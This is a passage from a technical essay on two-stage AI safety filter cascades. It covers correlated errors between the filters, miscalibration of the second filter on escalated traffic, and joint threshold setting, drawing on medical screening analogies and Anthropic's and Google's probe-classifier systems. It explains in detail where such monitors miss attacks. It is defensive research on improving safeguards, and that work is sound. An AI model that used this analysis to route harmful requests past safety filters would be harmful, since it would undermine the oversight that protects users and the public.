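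When nobody has measured the correlation, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend checking how much the result varies across the correlation's possible values. The pipeline's false-positive rate cannot exceed the lower of the two standalone rates, because the pipeline refuses an exchange only when both filters flag it. In the example, the pipeline's rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.149%.

The example probably understates the problem. Its filters' errors are dependent only because the traffic mixes different kinds of exchange, and within each kind the filters err independently. Real filters may also wrongly flag the same look-alikes, for instance because both react to the name of a pathogen. If the first filter flagged all 1,000 look-alikes that the second one flags, instead of 600 of them, the pipeline's false-positive rate would be 0.10% instead of 0.061%.

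When the first filter blocks what it flags and passes on the rest, shared misses do the damage. An attack gets through only if both filters miss it. With standalone sensitivities s₁ and s₂, the share of attacks that get through is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) + covariance

In the example, the blocking filter misses 31% of the 1,000 attacks. The second filter misses 10.4% of all attacks when run on its own, but 23.7% of the attacks that get past the blocking filter. As a result, 73 attacks get through both filters, rather than the 32 predicted by multiplying 31% by 10.4%. Shared false alarms matter less because the system refuses an exchange if either filter flags it, so a false alarm from both still causes only one refusal.

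Some medical researchers multiply the accuracy figures of successive tests even while warning against treating them as independent. Schleiss, Panther and colleagues (2023) did this in *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms*, a study of screening for cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can damage a baby's hearing. They multiplied the sensitivities of two hearing tests and two virus tests, 90% × 97% × 97% × 93%, to get 79%. The virus tests look for the same virus in saliva and in urine, and a baby who carries little of it might pass both. If so, the misses would overlap and the true sensitivity would be higher than 79%. The researchers call their results a mathematical exercise that needs a head-to-head trial.

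### Two tests on the same patients

To measure dependence between two tests, researchers have to give both to the same people, including those the first test cleared. Researchers have done this more often in medicine than with safety filters.

In the Oxford bowel-cancer data that Fanshawe and colleagues analysed, every patient took the same stool test twice. The first test flagged 129 people without cancer, and the second flagged 63 of them (49%). Of the 1,170 people without cancer whom the first test cleared, the second flagged 48 (4%). Overall, 4.8% of people without cancer tested positive twice, nearly six times the rate predicted by multiplying the two tests' false-positive rates. The correlation between the two results was 0.479 among people without cancer and 0.667 among those with it.

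The team also calculated what would happen if doctors acted on a positive result from either test. Working from the first test's figures and assuming independence, they predicted that a repeat test would raise sensitivity from 90% to 99%. Sensitivity stayed at 90%, because the repeat also missed the one cancer that the first test had missed. The false-positive rate rose less than predicted, to 13.6% instead of 18.9%. The data included only ten cancers, so the sensitivity figures are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 98% for the combined test.

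Cervical screening combines two tests. One detects human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer. The other is cytology, or the smear test, in which a specialist examines cervical cells under a microscope. A programme that tests everyone for HPV and uses cytology only for women who test positive is a cascade that escalates flagged cases.

Elie and Coste used data on 1,781 French women who had an HPV test, a smear test and a colposcopy (a magnified examination of the cervix), with a biopsy if the colposcopy showed anything abnormal. Among HPV-positive women, the smear test had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 24%. Among HPV-negative women, the rates were 64% and 7%. Combining the two groups gives about 89% and 10%. Using the smear test only after a positive HPV test would therefore raise both its sensitivity and its false-positive rate, as escalation does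 for the second filter in the example.

*Evaluation of cytology versus human papillomavirus-based cervical cancer screening algorithms in Bhutan* gives results for 1,048 women who took both tests. If any abnormal smear counts as positive, the smear test's false-positive rate was about 5.6% among all women and 14% among HPV-positive women. Women who were negative on both tests had no colposcopy and were counted as healthy, which should make little difference to these rates. The table compares the second test's false-positive rates in the three studies with those in the example.

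| Second test | Everyone | First test positive | First test negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated stool test, Oxford | 8.5% | 49% | 4.1% |
| Smear test after HPV test, France | 10% | 24% | 7% |
| Smear test after HPV test, Bhutan | 5.6% | 14% | 4.5% |
| Second filter in the example | 0.149% | 1.93% | 0.091% |

England tried this cascade on a much larger scale. *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* (Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues, 2022) reports on 403,269 women whose smears were read only if they first tested positive for HPV. Depending on the laboratory equipment, the smear test had a sensitivity of 69% or 73% for high-grade abnormalities and a false-positive rate of 27% or 23%. By comparison, the smear test wrongly flagged only 2.9% of women in general screening, according to a pooled analysis of European and North American studies cited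 in *New paradigms in cervical cancer prevention*.

By that comparison, the false-positive rate is eight or nine times as high after a positive HPV test. In France and Bhutan, where the same women provided both figures, it was about two and a half times as high. The larger gap also reflects differences between countries, age groups and definitions of an abnormal smear, so the French and Bhutanese studies are better guides to the effect of selection. For the same reason, if a second filter's false-positive rate in production differs from its rate on a public benchmark, escalation may not explain the whole difference.

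### What makes two filters err together

One cause of dependence is that the person doing the second test knows the result of the first. In the French study, the specialists who first read the smears also knew the women's clinical histories. They wrongly flagged 40% of healthy women who had been referred to clinics after an earlier abnormal smear, but 6% of healthy women at routine screening. When two pathologists reread the slides without knowing the histories, they wrongly flagged 23% and 8%, respectively. Knowing the history therefore accounted for part of the difference, and real differences between the women accounted for the rest. The gap between HPV-positive and HPV-negative women was practically the same in both readings.

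Knowing the first test's result can also improve the second test. In the English pilot, staff who knew that a woman was HPV-positive reported somewhat more abnormal smears, and the programme referred 4.0% of women directly for colposcopy instead of 3.6%. But the extra referrals found more high-grade abnormalities, and the precision of referrals stayed about the same or rose. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* reports a similar pattern one stage later. Doctors who knew the smear result identified both diseased and healthy women more accurately, but they also seem to have been biased towards agreeing with it. After a high-grade smear, they detected 75.5% of disease and wrongly flagged about 50% of healthy women. After a benign smear, they detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged about 19%. Some of that difference must come from the patients, since obvious disease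 is easier to see in both tests.

Anthropic's production system has this kind of dependence because the probe's logit has 55% of the weight in the final score. A look-alike with a high enough probe score can therefore be refused on a lower score from the second filter. This may still be the better design, because a decision based on both filters' evidence can be more accurate than one based on the second filter alone, as with the doctors who knew the smear result.

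Filters may also err together because they learned from the same data in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe and two fine-tuned classifiers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller model, on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the exchanges by suspiciousness less similarly than the two fine-tuned classifiers did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two fine-tuned classifiers.

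All three had learned from the same exchanges, and the probe's training labels came from another classifier of the same type. The lower agreement therefore probably comes from the probe's different structure and input, since it reads the chatbot's activations instead of the text. But the team measured agreement only on attack attempts, so the result doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier flag the same harmless exchanges, which determines the pipeline's false-positive rate. The probe did flag harmless scientific requests more often, and these are the harmless requests most likely to resemble what a filter against biological and chemical weapons is meant to catch.

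Low agreement on attacks can also be a disadvantage. If a system refuses an exchange only when both filters flag it, an attack escapes whenever either filter misses it. Fanshawe and colleagues note that under this rule sensitivity is higher when the two tests tend to catch the same cases. A developer who escalates flagged exchanges therefore wants filters that agree about attacks and disagree about look-alikes. Anthropic's averaging makes agreement about attacks less necessary, because a high probe score can make up for a low classifier score. Averaging doesn't help when the probe scores an attack too low to escalate it.

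Using a different kind of evidence for the second test seems to reduce shared false alarms but not eliminate them. Among people without the disease, the correlation was 0.48 when the Oxford patients repeated the same stool test. For the HPV test and the smear test, the published counts give a correlation of about 0.2 in France and 0.14 in Bhutan. The comparison is rough because the diseases and populations differ, but even the lowest of these correlations is higher than the 0.083 that multiplies the example's false alarms by thirteen.

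The HPV test detects viral DNA and the smear test relies on the shape of cells, but they still err together because their errors have a common cause. Elie and Coste explain that the virus changes the appearance of the cells. A woman who has the infection but no precancerous growth can therefore test positive on both. Similarly, a classifier that reads the text and a probe that reads activations could both flag a harmless question about how a nerve agent affects the body because of its subject.

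A second source of evidence helps most when it is unaffected by whatever misled the first filter. A filter that reads only requests may flag a question about the Equifax breach because it resembles a request for help with an attack. If the chatbot answers with a history of the breach and no working code, the response gives a second filter good grounds to clear the exchange. If a useful answer requires technical detail, the response may look as suspicious as the request, and both filters may flag the exchange.

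## What selection does to calibrated scores

A score that is calibrated on all traffic can be miscalibrated on escalated traffic. Suppose 80% of all exchanges with a score of 0.8 are attacks. If the first filter escalates most of those attacks but few of the harmless exchanges with the same score, attacks will make up more than 80% of the escalated exchanges that score 0.8.

The exact condition is short. If the second filter's scores are calibrated on all traffic, they stay calibrated after escalation if and only if, for every score s that occurs among the escalated exchanges,

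P(attack | score = s, escalated) = P(attack | score = s)

Once the score is known, the fact that the first filter escalated the exchange adds no information about whether the exchange is an attack.

When the condition fails, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For attacks,

P(attack | s, escalated) = P(attack | s) × P(escalated | attack, s) / P(escalated | s)

and the same equation holds with "harmless" in place of "attack". Dividing the first equation by the second removes the common denominator and leaves

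odds after = odds before × P(escalated | attack, s) / P(escalated | harmless, s)

The last fraction is the multiplier for score s. It equals 1 exactly when the first filter escalates equal shares of the attacks and harmless exchanges with that score. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) reaches the same result for training data with missing examples, where the correction for any two-class problem requires only a ratio of this kind and a ratio of 1 means no change.

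### Three cases

Escalation leaves the second filter's scores calibrated if each score is the true probability of attack given everything the first filter used, because the first filter's decision then adds no further information. A second filter that reads text could in principle meet this standard even if the first filter is a probe on activations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that activations are a fixed function of what the model has read, so they cannot contain evidence that the full text lacks. A second filter that reads less than the chatbot did, such as only the latest exchange of a long conversation, does not meet the standard.

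Calibration alone is a much weaker property. A filter that gave every exchange in the example a score of 0.001 would be calibrated on all traffic, but its scores would be far too low on escalated traffic, where 2.7% of exchanges are attacks.

The second case is conditional independence, where the first filter's decision doesn't depend on the second filter's score, either among attacks or among harmless exchanges. The multiplier is then the same for every score. It equals the first filter's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, which is 27.6 in the example. Multiplying the odds by 27.6 adds its natural logarithm, 3.3, to the log-odds of every score. A score of 0.01 should become 0.22, 0.1 should become 0.75, and 0.5 should become 0.97. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models that output decisions instead of text, gives the same log-odds shift as the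 right correction when only the base rate changes.

In the third case, the filters share errors, and the shift depends on the score. The second filter in the example only flags or clears, so it has two possible scores. On all traffic, 37.6% of its flags would be correct, so the calibrated score for a flag is 0.376. Among escalated exchanges, 56.9% of its flags are correct. A developer who added the constant 3.3 to the log-odds would expect 94% of them to be correct.

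The correct multiplier for a flag is only 2.2, because the first filter escalates 90% of the attacks and 41% of the harmless exchanges that the second filter would flag if it ran on all traffic. Most of those harmless exchanges are look-alikes. The multiplier for a cleared exchange is 21, because the first filter escalates 65% of the attacks and 3.1% of the harmless exchanges that the second filter would clear. This raises the chance that a cleared exchange is an attack from about 1 in 9,600 to about 1 in 460.

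The original 37.6% was an average over two groups. Attacks make up 56.9% of the exchanges that both filters flag, but only 9.4% of those that only the second filter flags. The cascade removes the exchanges that the first filter clears, so the attack rate among those the second filter flags rises from 37.6% to 56.9%.

The other routing rules give different multipliers:

| | All traffic | Flagged go on | Cleared go on | Uncertain go on |
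|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.031% | 0.58% |
| Attacks among the second filter's flags | 37.6% | 56.9% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| Same, as predicted by a constant shift | – | 94% | 15.7% | 78% |

The constant shift works fairly well when the second filter receives the exchanges that the first filter cleared, because the first filter blocks so few harmless exchanges that their mix hardly changes. It fails worst when the second filter receives the exchanges that the first filter scored as uncertain. Attacks are almost six times as common among these as in all traffic, but a flag from the second filter is weaker evidence of an attack than before. This is because the first filter has already handled most of the obvious attacks that the second would have flagged, while 40% of the harmless exchanges that the second would flag still reach it. Correcting for the base rate would therefore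 move the score in the wrong direction.

### How well calibrated real filters are

The calculation assumes that scores are calibrated on all traffic, although most real filters are less well calibrated than this. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by the model's confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

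Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models (language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe) on the same items from seven public safety benchmarks. The general-purpose models had ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368, and all six were overconfident. On the benchmarks Hu used to compare the two types, the guard models had a lower average ECE, 0.13 against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine guard models and found that six tended to be overconfident.

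Half of Hu's items were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 80% of the items scored 0.8 on such a benchmark were harmful. If only the base rate changed, attacks would make up 10% of the example's escalated exchanges with that score, and 0.4% of all exchanges with that score. A developer who takes a filter's scores from a balanced benchmark therefore has to make a large correction even before accounting for selection.

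The error also differs between harmful and harmless items. For Llama-3.1-8B, Hu found an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because the model flagged 85% of harmless content. OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful content, showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. Its overall ECE of 0.127 was almost the lowest of the six models, so a model can have a low overall ECE and still miss more than half of the harmful content.

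Some guard models are less well calibrated on harmless look-alikes, which are much more common after escalation. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of 13 guard models on seven datasets. One dataset, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard had an ECE of 0.033 on XSTest, which mixes such prompts with unsafe ones, but 0.238 on PHTest. NemoGuard's ECE rose from 0.105 to 0.305 and the smaller Granite Guardian's from 0.228 to 0.654, while Llama Guard 4's fell from 0.133 to 0.070. Because the effect varies between models, a developer has to check the particular one. PHTest also contains no attacks, so these results don't measure calibration on escalated traffic, which mixes attacks with look-alikes.

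Probes can also be miscalibrated. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that the calibration of its three best probe designs varied from dataset to dataset. The probes mostly gave lower scores than GPT-4o, which the researchers used as their standard. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) describe safety probes as known to be miscalibrated, and say that an earlier team therefore ranked inputs for escalation instead of relying on absolute scores.

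Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how probes' false-positive rates at a fixed threshold change when the traffic changes. They did not measure ECE, but the same change in scores affects it too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used 200 curated instructions to set thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On real users' prompts, a linear probe then flagged between 12.4% and 19.8% of harmless ones, depending on the chatbot. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts instead brought false positives back to about 5%, but the probe's average detection rate fell from 95% to 71% on one chatbot and from 77% to 40% on another. Gao tested monitors for AI agents with thresholds meant to raise false alarms in 10% of cases, and the actual rates were 18.7% to 20.0%.

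In the two studies, the false-positive rate doubled, tripled or quadrupled when the prompts came from a different source, even though no first filter had selected the traffic. In the example, selection raises it thirteenfold.

Calibration measurements on traffic that a first filter has escalated are hard to find. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a cascade that sends uncertain prompts from a small classifier to a larger model, and reports an ECE of 1.12% for the larger model on all 607 test prompts. In a live test of the cascade, only 7 of 130 prompts reached the larger model. The larger model may be just as well calibrated on escalated prompts, but the 1.12% figure doesn't show this because it covers the whole test set, and seven prompts are too few to tell.

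Miscalibration in the first filter can also determine which inputs reach the second. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that escalates prompts when a lightweight word-based classifier has low confidence. In tests on attacks from sources absent from the training data, the lightweight classifier labeled 72% of them harmless with high confidence. These attacks never reached the larger model, so no correction to that model's scores could recover them. One of the paper's lightweight classifiers had undergone standard calibration, but on data that lacked those sources.

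Overall calibration error is a poor way to detect missed attacks in any case. Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that m attacks with scores near zero can add at most m/N to the ECE of N exchanges. In the example, the 104 attacks that the second filter would clear on all traffic can add no more than 0.0001. The limit rises to 0.002 on escalated traffic, which is still negligible. One detector that Biswas tested had an ECE of 0.062 on a mixture of attacks and harmless documents, but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

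Biswas gets the second number, 0.907, by comparing each attack's score with 1, but calibrated scores don't have to be close to 1 on attacks. The constant score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated on the example's traffic and would get 0.999 on this measure. The detector gave most of the attacks very low scores, which is bad for anyone relying on it, but this is a failure to tell attacks from harmless text as much as a failure of calibration.

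### Correcting the scores

Several standard methods adjust scores to new traffic. The table lists the score each would give an exchange that both filters flag in the example. The correct score is 56.9%. For methods that need labels, the table assumes the labels are correct and plentiful.

| Method | What it assumes | Result for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Escalation adds nothing to the score | 37.6% |
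| Prior correction, base rate known | Only the base rate has changed | 94% |
| Prior correction, base rate estimated | The same, and the scores were calibrated before | 97% |
| Covariate-shift weighting on the second filter's score | Escalation adds nothing to the score | 37.6% |
| Refitting on escalated traffic | The first filter and the traffic stay the same | 56.9% |
| Calibration within groups, with escalated exchanges as a group | The groups include the ones that matter | 56.9% |
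| Joint model of both scores | Each pair of scores keeps its meaning | 56.9% |

Prior correction is the constant shift under its usual name, "prior" being the statistical term for a base rate. Its formula is usually credited to Saerens and colleagues (2002). It assumes that attacks look the same as before and harmless exchanges look the same as before, and that only their proportions differ. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, extends the formula to any change in traffic by adding a factor for how much more or less common each input has become within its class. For a flag in the example, the full multiplier is

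27.6 × (92.2% / 89.6%) / (1.93% / 0.149%) = 2.2

The 27.6 is the change in base rate. The two fractions show how much more often the second filter flags attacks and harmless exchanges after escalation. Prior correction sets both to 1, which is nearly right for attacks but off by a factor of 13 for harmless exchanges.

Saerens and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the new base rate without labels, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) explains the steps. The method starts from the old base rate, adjusts every score to that rate, averages the adjusted scores to get a new rate, and repeats until the rate stops changing. In the example, the first pass gives 1.6% and the process settles at 4.7%, but the true rate is 2.7%. The second filter flags 4.4% of escalated exchanges, and the method counts nearly all of these as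 attacks because it still assumes a flag rate of only 0.149% on harmless exchanges.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that this procedure finds the true base rate only if the classifier is completely calibrated. The example's filter is completely calibrated on all traffic, but the procedure still fails because look-alikes have become more common among the harmless exchanges. The failure is also hard to spot, because the procedure adjusts the base rate until it matches the average corrected score. A developer who knows the true base rate and applies the constant shift can see the mismatch, since the corrected scores average 4.4% instead of 2.7%.

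Prior correction can improve calibration only slightly even when its assumption holds. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, resampled five text datasets so that only the class proportions changed, as prior correction assumes. For Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities over a list of options, label-free correction reduced calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, with no significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibration with labelled examples reduced the error much more.

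Covariate-shift weighting assumes instead that exchanges with the same features are equally likely to be attacks before and after selection. The developer weights a labelled sample so that its features match those of the target traffic. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) weights each example in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. To go from all traffic to escalated traffic, a developer would instead weight each labelled exchange by its chance of escalation.

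Whether reweighting works depends on the features. If the only feature is the second filter's score, attacks and harmless exchanges with the same score get the same weight, and the 37.6% doesn't change. If the features include the first filter's score, every escalated exchange gets the same positive weight and every other exchange gets zero, so the method amounts to refitting on escalated traffic. A developer also can't reweight escalated exchanges to represent all traffic, because the method requires every exchange to have some chance of selection, and those that the first filter clears have none.

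Refitting means learning a new mapping from scores to probabilities on labelled exchanges that the first filter escalated. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds by one number. Hu found that this reduced the ECE of the six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It has helped guard models less. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Google's ShieldGemma models by 20% to 34%, from above 0.48. On a set of adversarial prompts in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, it lowered Llama Guard's ECE only from 69.3% to 65.6%.

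Temperature scaling cannot move a score from below 0.5 to above it, because dividing log-odds by a positive number does not change their sign. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of instructions hidden in text, temperature scaling roughly halved the ECE of two detectors, but they still wrongly flagged exactly as many difficult harmless prompts. In the example, a flag has to go from 37.6% to 56.9%, which no temperature can achieve. A linear correction to the log-odds, with a slope of 0.74 and an intercept of 0.65, gives the right probability for both a flag and a clearance. However, a straight line can always fit two values, and a filter with a continuous score may need a more flexible curve.

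A refitted score is reliable only to the extent that the traffic the filter later scores matches the traffic used for fitting. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The ECE didn't improve consistently, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. In a cascade, the developer can cause such a mismatch by changing the first filter. Suppose the developer replaced the example's first filter with one that had the same overall rates but didn't distinguish between the kinds of exchange within each class. The base rate after escalation would stay at 2.7%, but the constant shift would be correct, and a flag that used to mean 56.9% would mean 94%.

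A developer can also require scores to be calibrated within each of several groups at once, which computer scientists call multicalibration. If the escalated exchanges are one of the groups, scores that meet this requirement are calibrated for them by definition. The correct score for a flagged exchange is 56.9% if the first filter escalated it and 9.4% if the first filter cleared it. To assign different scores in the two cases, the second filter needs the first filter's decision as an input or has to extract the same information from the text.

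Grouping exchanges by content can also help if it separates the cases that the first filter treats differently. Suppose a classifier could sort the example's exchanges into borderline ones (disguised attacks and look-alikes) and clear-cut ones (plain attacks and ordinary exchanges), without knowing which were attacks. The first filter escalates 60% of both disguised attacks and look-alikes, so the chance that a flagged borderline exchange is an attack stays at 17.4% after escalation. Among clear-cut exchanges, it escalates 99% of attacks and 2% of the rest, so multiplying the odds by a constant 49.5 correctly raises that chance from 58.4% to 98.6%. Prior correction therefore works within each group, although it fails on all the exchanges together. Real groups would separate these cases less cleanly, and calibrating by topic, such as biology or cybersecurity, wouldn't help much if each topic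 had its own mixture of ordinary questions and look-alikes.

The last method is to estimate the probability of attack from both scores together. Since the first filter's score determines the routing, a model that includes this score already accounts for escalation, as in the first of the three cases. Anthropic's weighted sum of two logits is a simple example, though a weighted sum is not automatically calibrated. The weights must also account for evidence that the filters share. If the filters erred independently within each class, the right log-odds would be the sum of the two filters' calibrated log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate. In the example, that formula gives 94% for an exchange that both filters flag, which is too high because it counts the resemblance to an attack twice.

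Unlike refitting on escalated traffic, a joint model distinguishes an exchange that barely passed the first threshold from one that passed it easily. It also stays valid if the developer raises that threshold, because each pair of scores still maps to the same probability. Lowering the threshold is harder because the second filter then receives exchanges whose first-filter scores were previously too low to reach it. The developer has no labelled pairs of scores for these exchanges unless both filters have also run on a sample of cleared traffic.

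## Setting thresholds for the filters together

A cascade that escalates flagged exchanges has at least two thresholds. One determines which exchanges reach the second filter, and the other determines which of those the system refuses. Users only notice the combined result, so a developer needs to set the thresholds together. Setting each one alone on general traffic is easier, but the combined result can be far from what the developer intended, because the second filter makes different errors on the exchanges it receives than on general traffic.

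### One threshold at a time

Suppose the developer in the example wants the whole pipeline to refuse at most 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The first filter escalates 3.16% of them, so the second filter may flag at most

0.05% / 3.16% = 1.58%

of the harmless exchanges that reach it. On general traffic the second filter flags only 0.149%, which suggests that the developer could loosen it tenfold. On escalated traffic it flags 1.93%, so it is already too loose. If the developer loosened it to 1.58% on general traffic, and the first filter still escalated 41% of its false alarms, the pipeline would refuse 0.65% of harmless exchanges, thirteen times the target.

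A cautious developer could instead set the second filter to flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges on general traffic. The pipeline refuses only what the second filter flags, so it could not exceed the target. But at its current setting, the first filter removes 59% of the false alarms that the second would raise alone, so the pipeline would fall well below the target. The second filter would be stricter than the target requires and would miss attacks it could have caught.

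To set the thresholds together, the developer counts the whole pipeline's errors on the same labelled traffic for each pair of thresholds. The second filter needs to run only on the exchanges that pass the loosest threshold considered for the first filter. The developer then picks the pair that stops the most attacks while meeting the false-alarm target and staying within the computing budget.

In the example, the pipeline raises 610 false alarms, 600 of them on look-alikes. To reach 0.05% without changing the first filter, it can raise at most about 500. The second filter's flag rate on look-alikes must therefore fall from 5% to 4.1%. The stricter threshold will probably also miss some attacks, which the developer can count using the second filter's scores on escalated attacks.

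Trying every combination of thresholds becomes impractical when a cascade has many stages. *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (2015), on object detection in images, instead adjusts one threshold at a time. Its method starts with thresholds that detect every object in the training data, then repeatedly makes a small change at the stage with the best trade-off between computation saved and detections lost. It calculates the cascade's detection rate as the product of the stages' rates, which is correct if these are conditional rates.

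The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Suppose loosening the first threshold slightly would catch one more attack but add three false alarms, while catching one more by loosening the second would add ten. The developer could then loosen the first and tighten the second, catching as many attacks as before with fewer false alarms. At the best pair of thresholds, no such adjustment can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks.

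### The best rule for two scores

Even the best pair of separate thresholds may not make the best use of two scores. If the filters give an exchange the scores x₁ and x₂, the likelihood ratio is

Λ(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁, x₂ | attack) / P(x₁, x₂ | harmless)

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule that catches the most attacks at a given false-positive rate refuses the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio for a pair of scores is the share of attacks caught by refusing all exchanges with that pair, divided by the amount this adds to the false-positive rate. If a rule skips a pair with a high ratio and includes one with a low ratio, swapping them would always improve it.

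McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, applied the lemma to cancer screening with several blood markers. They showed that using the probability of disease given all the markers as the combined score gives the highest sensitivity at every false-positive rate.

A developer can use this probability instead of the likelihood ratio because both rank exchanges in the same order. The odds of attack are the base-rate odds multiplied by Λ. Broemeling (2011) points out in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* that a transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the trade-off between sensitivity and false positives unchanged. McIntosh and Pepe conclude that ordinary binary regression can supply the weights for the markers, at least in large samples.

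The example has only four possible combinations of results. The table shows their likelihood ratios if both filters read all the traffic.

| First filter | Second filter | Attacks | Harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 805 | 610 | 1,319 |
| Clears | Flags | 91 | 880 | 103 |
| Flags | Clears | 68 | 30,970 | 2.2 |
| Clears | Clears | 36 | 966,540 | 0.04 |

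The cascade refuses the exchanges in the top row. The best way to stop more attacks would be to also refuse the exchanges that only the second filter flags, which would add about ten false alarms for each additional attack stopped, but the cascade never runs the second filter on them. It could instead refuse those that only the first filter flags, but this would add about 456 false alarms per attack. The practical option is to lower the first threshold so that more exchanges reach the second filter. This uses some of the computing that the cascade was meant to save.

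When scores are continuous, a rule with two separate thresholds requires a high enough score from each filter. A likelihood-ratio rule usually lets a very high score from one filter make up for a middling score from the other.Dependence between the filters changes how much weight each score should get. Suppose the scores follow a joint normal distribution among attacks and another among harmless exchanges, with the same spread and correlation in both. Let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps between each filter's average score for attacks and for harmless exchanges, measured in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation within each class. The best rule is then a weighted sum, with weights in the ratio

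(d₁ − ρ·d₂) : (d₂ − ρ·d₁)

For gaps of 2 and 3, the weaker filter gets 40% of the weight if the filters are independent and 31% if their correlation is 0.3. It gets no weight at a correlation of 2/3, because its score then adds no information to the stronger filter's score.

### Anthropic's settings

Cunningham and colleagues set the two thresholds in Anthropic's first cascade separately, using different data. They set the first filter to catch nearly all attacks from internal tests, and the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone.

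This procedure limits the pipeline's errors without measuring them directly. The pipeline can't refuse more than 0.1% of WildChat, because it refuses only what the second filter flags. The share of attacks it misses can't exceed the sum of the shares the two filters miss. If the first filter missed 1% of attacks and the second missed 10%, for example, the pipeline would stop at least 89%. Since the first filter misses few known attacks, setting the second filter's threshold separately should let through few attacks beyond those the second filter itself misses.

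The procedure may still leave some of the false-alarm allowance unused. Calculating how much requires the refusal rate the second filter would have if it read all production traffic, which the paper does not give. The older single classifier, with the same WildChat setting, refused 0.038% of production traffic, almost the same as the cascade's 0.036%. But Anthropic fine-tuned that classifier from an earlier model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first filter.

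The later system's weighted sum of logits is closer to a likelihood-ratio rule. With weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, each unit of probe logit lowers the classifier logit needed for a refusal by 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22. If the final threshold were a logit of zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%, an exchange with a probe score of 90% would need a classifier score of only 6% to be refused, while one with a probe score of 20% would need 84%.

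In earlier experiments, the team tried a range of weights for each pair of filters and kept those that let the fewest attacks through. Equal weights were close to optimal for the probe and the Haiku classifier, and the production weights are close to equal. The team chose the experimental weights using the same attacks it reported results on, which could make the combination look slightly better than it is. This bias is probably small, since the results changed little near equal weights.

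The team also tested how much traffic the second filter needed to process. They varied the probe's escalation threshold while setting each combined system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They judged exchanges below the escalation threshold on the probe's score alone. On the attack dataset, the combined system could stop more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the classifier's compute. This comparison is a form of joint threshold choice because the false-alarm target applies to the combined system.

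Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the later system, compared with five in 569,000 on the first cascade. The first cascade's rate would give between one and two in 198,000 attempts, so these counts are too small to show whether the later system stops more attacks.

### Google's weights for errors

Instead of capping false alarms, a developer can assign a cost to each kind of error and minimise the total. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

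weighted error = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weights)

The team weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on look-alikes at 2. Because attacks are very rare in real traffic, it wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts but would accept some on look-alikes. It chose the thresholds on data that contained no look-alikes, so the look-alike weight affected only the reported test results.

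These weights are easy to misread because they apply to rates. In the example's traffic, 1% of ordinary exchanges is 9,790, while 1% of attacks is 10. If a developer applied Google's weights to this traffic, with one error rate for each kind of exchange, a missed attack would count as much as 98 false alarms on ordinary exchanges or 50 on look-alikes. A false alarm on a look-alike would count about twice as much as one on an ordinary exchange, even though the weight for look-alikes is lower.

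An earlier version of Google's measure gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With those weights, the probe design the team later selected raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 0.7% under the final weights. But it missed 17% of plain attacks, compared with 9% under the final weights, and 70% of rewritten attacks, compared with 42%. The team raised the weight because the probe missed so many attacks.

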